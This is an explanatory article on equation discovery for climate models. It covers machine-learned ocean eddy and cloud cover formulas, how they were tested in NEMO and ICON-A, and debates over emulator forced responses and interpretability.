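Ocean eddies are swirling currents, typically 10 to 100 km wide, that contain most of the ocean's kinetic energy. Many climate models have grids too coarse to represent eddies fully, so the models miss some of the energy that small eddies pass to larger currents. Modellers compensate with a parameterisation, a rule that estimates the effect of the missing motion from the currents the model does represent.

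In 2020, Zanna and Bolton used sparse regression to find such a rule in data from a detailed simulation. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023) describes this as apparently the first use of automated equation discovery for climate. The formula uses the rates at which the water spins (ζ), shears (D) and stretches (S) at each point. In the form that ocean models now use, it is

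T₁₁ = −γΔ² [½(ζ² + D² + S²) − ζD]

T₂₂ = −γΔ² [½(ζ² + D² + S²) + ζD]

T₁₂ = −γΔ² ζS

The three values of T describe how the missing eddies carry momentum from place to place. Δ is the grid spacing, and γ (gamma) is a number that modellers adjust.

You can check much of the formula by reading it. Halving the grid spacing cuts the correction to a quarter for the same flow, which makes sense because a finer grid misses less. The model uses only differences in T between neighbouring points, so the formula moves momentum around without creating any. The formula also resembles one that earlier researchers had derived from theory, according to Kamm, Perezhogin and colleagues in *Assessing Data-Driven Eddy-Parameterizations in an Atlantic Sector Model*. The resemblance is reassuring, though it means the algorithm partly rediscovered a known result.

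In 2026, Kamm and colleagues tested the formula in a simplified Atlantic, using the ocean model NEMO. They compared it with a neural network of about 250,000 weights and with an older scheme that uses no AI, judging all three against a simulation with a grid four times finer. They first adjusted each method so that total kinetic energy matched the finer simulation's as closely as possible, then compared the details over 30 years.

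The formula outperformed the network on every measure and brought heat transport close to that in the finer simulation, but the older scheme did about as well. None of the three corrected the Gulf Stream, which remained too weak and too broad and left the coast too far south.

The comparison between the formula and the network was uneven, because the formula contains the grid spacing, while the network was given no information about the grid and was trained only on ocean surface data. Kamm and colleagues think the missing grid information was a major reason for the network's poor performance, so a better-designed network might have done well.

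The formula also needed adjustment. An earlier team found that it passed too little energy to larger currents and added a smoothing filter. Kamm and colleagues then had to raise γ from 2 to 3.

Shi, Perezhogin and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Data-Driven Eddy Parameterization on Climate State*, added the formula to a model of the ocean and atmosphere together. Over 40 simulated years, the ocean had about 13% more kinetic energy than without the formula. It also carried more heat towards the poles, and the jet stream shifted towards the equator. The effects were substantial, but the model's only continent was a strip of land from pole to pole, so the results cannot be compared directly with the real climate.

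### A formula for cloud cover

Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, tested a formula for how much of each grid cell is cloudy. An equation-search program had found it in simulations detailed enough to represent storms. The formula adds three parts. One depends on humidity and temperature, another on how humidity changes with height, and the third on cloud water and ice:

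−1 / (w/1.47 + i/0.344 + 0.615)

Here w and i are the milligrams of cloud water and ice in each kilogram of air. The third part is close to zero when there is plenty of either. At 100% humidity and −16 °C, assuming humidity does not change with height, the other parts add up to about 1.05, so plenty of water or ice means complete cloud cover. With no water or ice, the third part is −1.63, so the total falls below zero and the sky is clear, as it should be.

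The same check reveals a weakness. In air 40 °C colder, the total stays above zero even without water or ice, so a model needs a separate rule to prevent clouds in that case. You can find this with a pocket calculator, whereas with a neural network you would have to try many combinations of inputs.

Grundner and colleagues put the formula into an atmosphere model called ICON-A and tuned the old and new versions by the same automatic method. In 20-year simulations, the formula reduced the error in cloud cover by 15.4% worldwide and by 75.8% over the Southern Ocean. It worsened an existing excess of cloud over Canada and Greenland and hardly changed the error in rainfall.

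They then made the sea surface 4 °C warmer everywhere. Cloud tops rose and low cloud decreased outside the polar regions, in line with physical theory and many other climate models. Most emulators in AIMIP failed a similar test. This test was easier for the cloud formula, though, because ICON-A still calculated the winds, heat and moisture from physics.

Formulas are also easier to add to existing climate models. Gavin Schmidt reports that climate models with successful machine-learned parts are still scarce. One reason is that most climate models use the programming language Fortran and most machine learning uses Python, which makes the two hard to combine. To use their neural network, Kamm and colleagues had to send the currents to a separate Python program at every time step and wait for its output. A modeller can type a formula directly into the Fortran code.

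This advantage may not last. Schmidt describes an August 2026 preprint in which AI agents quickly translated a complete ocean model into JAX, a machine-learning framework.

### Why simulations make testing easier

To test an eddy or cloud formula, researchers average a detailed simulation onto a coarse grid and calculate what the formula should give in each cell. Grundner and colleagues used an atmosphere model with an 80 km grid and 47 levels, which has about 3.7 million cells. Neighbouring cells are similar, so a single snapshot contains far fewer independent examples than cells, but it still covers storms, deserts and both poles. The Oxford team had 876 months of data for three indices, covering fewer than four 20-year cycles.

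Researchers can also create new data when they need it. If they suspect that a cloud formula will fail in a warmer world, they can run a detailed simulation of one. Studies that rely on twentieth-century ocean observations don't have this option, because there is only one historical record.

A formula learned from a flawed simulation will probably repeat its flaws. Simulations can also take too much computing power to run for long. Kamm and colleagues could run only 30 years at the finest resolution, so they could not tell whether the formula improved the simulation of the slow circulation, which takes centuries to adjust.

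Huntingford and colleagues propose deriving the equations of low-order models from the output of full climate models. For the North Atlantic, you could cut a 4,000-year simulation into 54 pieces of 73 years and run SINDy on each. If most pieces gave similar terms and coefficients, 73 years would probably be enough to find them. If the rainfall terms differed from piece to piece, the rainfall terms found in the real record would be hard to trust.

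### Would the equations respond correctly to a disturbance?

A model can imitate a system's normal behaviour and still respond wrongly when something disturbs it. Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, demonstrated this with a simple three-variable system. He generated 10 million time steps, far more data than any climate record contains, and fitted models to them.

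When Falasca used all three variables, a neural network with random forcing reproduced both the normal variations and the response to a sudden push. He then made two of the variables much faster and gave the network only the slow one, as if nobody had measured the others. With random forcing of constant strength, the model did not closely match the normal variations or capture how a push changes their size. Letting the strength of the forcing depend on the slow variable helped, but the effects of a push still faded too slowly. The model came close to the correct response only when he also averaged the data over short periods.

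He concludes that the choice of variables and the treatment of everything left out are critical. He recommends small models with random forcing, designed for a particular purpose, as an alternative to emulators that try to reproduce the whole climate.

This supports the Oxford team's decision to use a few slowly changing indices and average them over 12 months. It also suggests two weaknesses in their equations, which have no random forcing and no variable for the AMOC. The team tested the equations on forecasts and long-run behaviour, but Falasca's results show that a model can do well on such tests and still respond incorrectly to a disturbance.

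The team could test the response directly by running the equations many times both with and without a temporary increase in N, then comparing the average sea temperatures. They could check the result against Khatri and colleagues' simulations, in which the subpolar ocean cools and later warms after a positive NAO winter. This comparison would be rough because A covers a much larger area, but it would test cause and effect, which matching past records cannot do.

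### What does "interpretable" mean for 26 coefficients?

Schneider argues that when people must act on a prediction before anyone can check it, they need "an auditable causal chain" from the inputs to the result, whose links scientists can test one by one. This is a higher standard than being able to read an equation.

The El Niño model that Huntingford and colleagues describe comes close to meeting it. Its equation for the surface temperature of the eastern Pacific, T, is

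dT/dt = −α(T − R) − (w/H)(T − B)

The first term pulls the temperature towards R, the value it would reach if no currents moved heat. The second represents water at temperature B rising from below at speed w into a surface layer of depth H. Oceanographers can estimate w and H from measurements and check whether the model uses realistic values. They cannot do the same for the −1.72 in the Oxford term −1.72AP, which may combine the effects of several processes.

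The number of coefficients matters less than whether you can study them separately. The cloud formula has ten, but its three parts are added together, so the effect of cloud water does not depend on humidity. In the Oxford equations, the effect of each index depends on the other two, and large terms often nearly cancel each other.

Interpreting an equation one term at a time can be misleading. The Oxford team based its hypothesis that a cool ocean favours a positive NAO in dry years on the term 2.08AP alone, but the full equation supports it only in very dry conditions.

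Huntingford and colleagues call equation discovery a form of interpretable AI because people can read what it produces, but they add that complex equations may need explainable AI, a set of methods for making sense of black-box models. For the 26-term model, the most useful method may be the one the anonymous referee suggested, deleting terms and rerunning the equations. You could do the same with a neural network or a full climate model, but three equations are much quicker to run, and you know exactly what you have changed.
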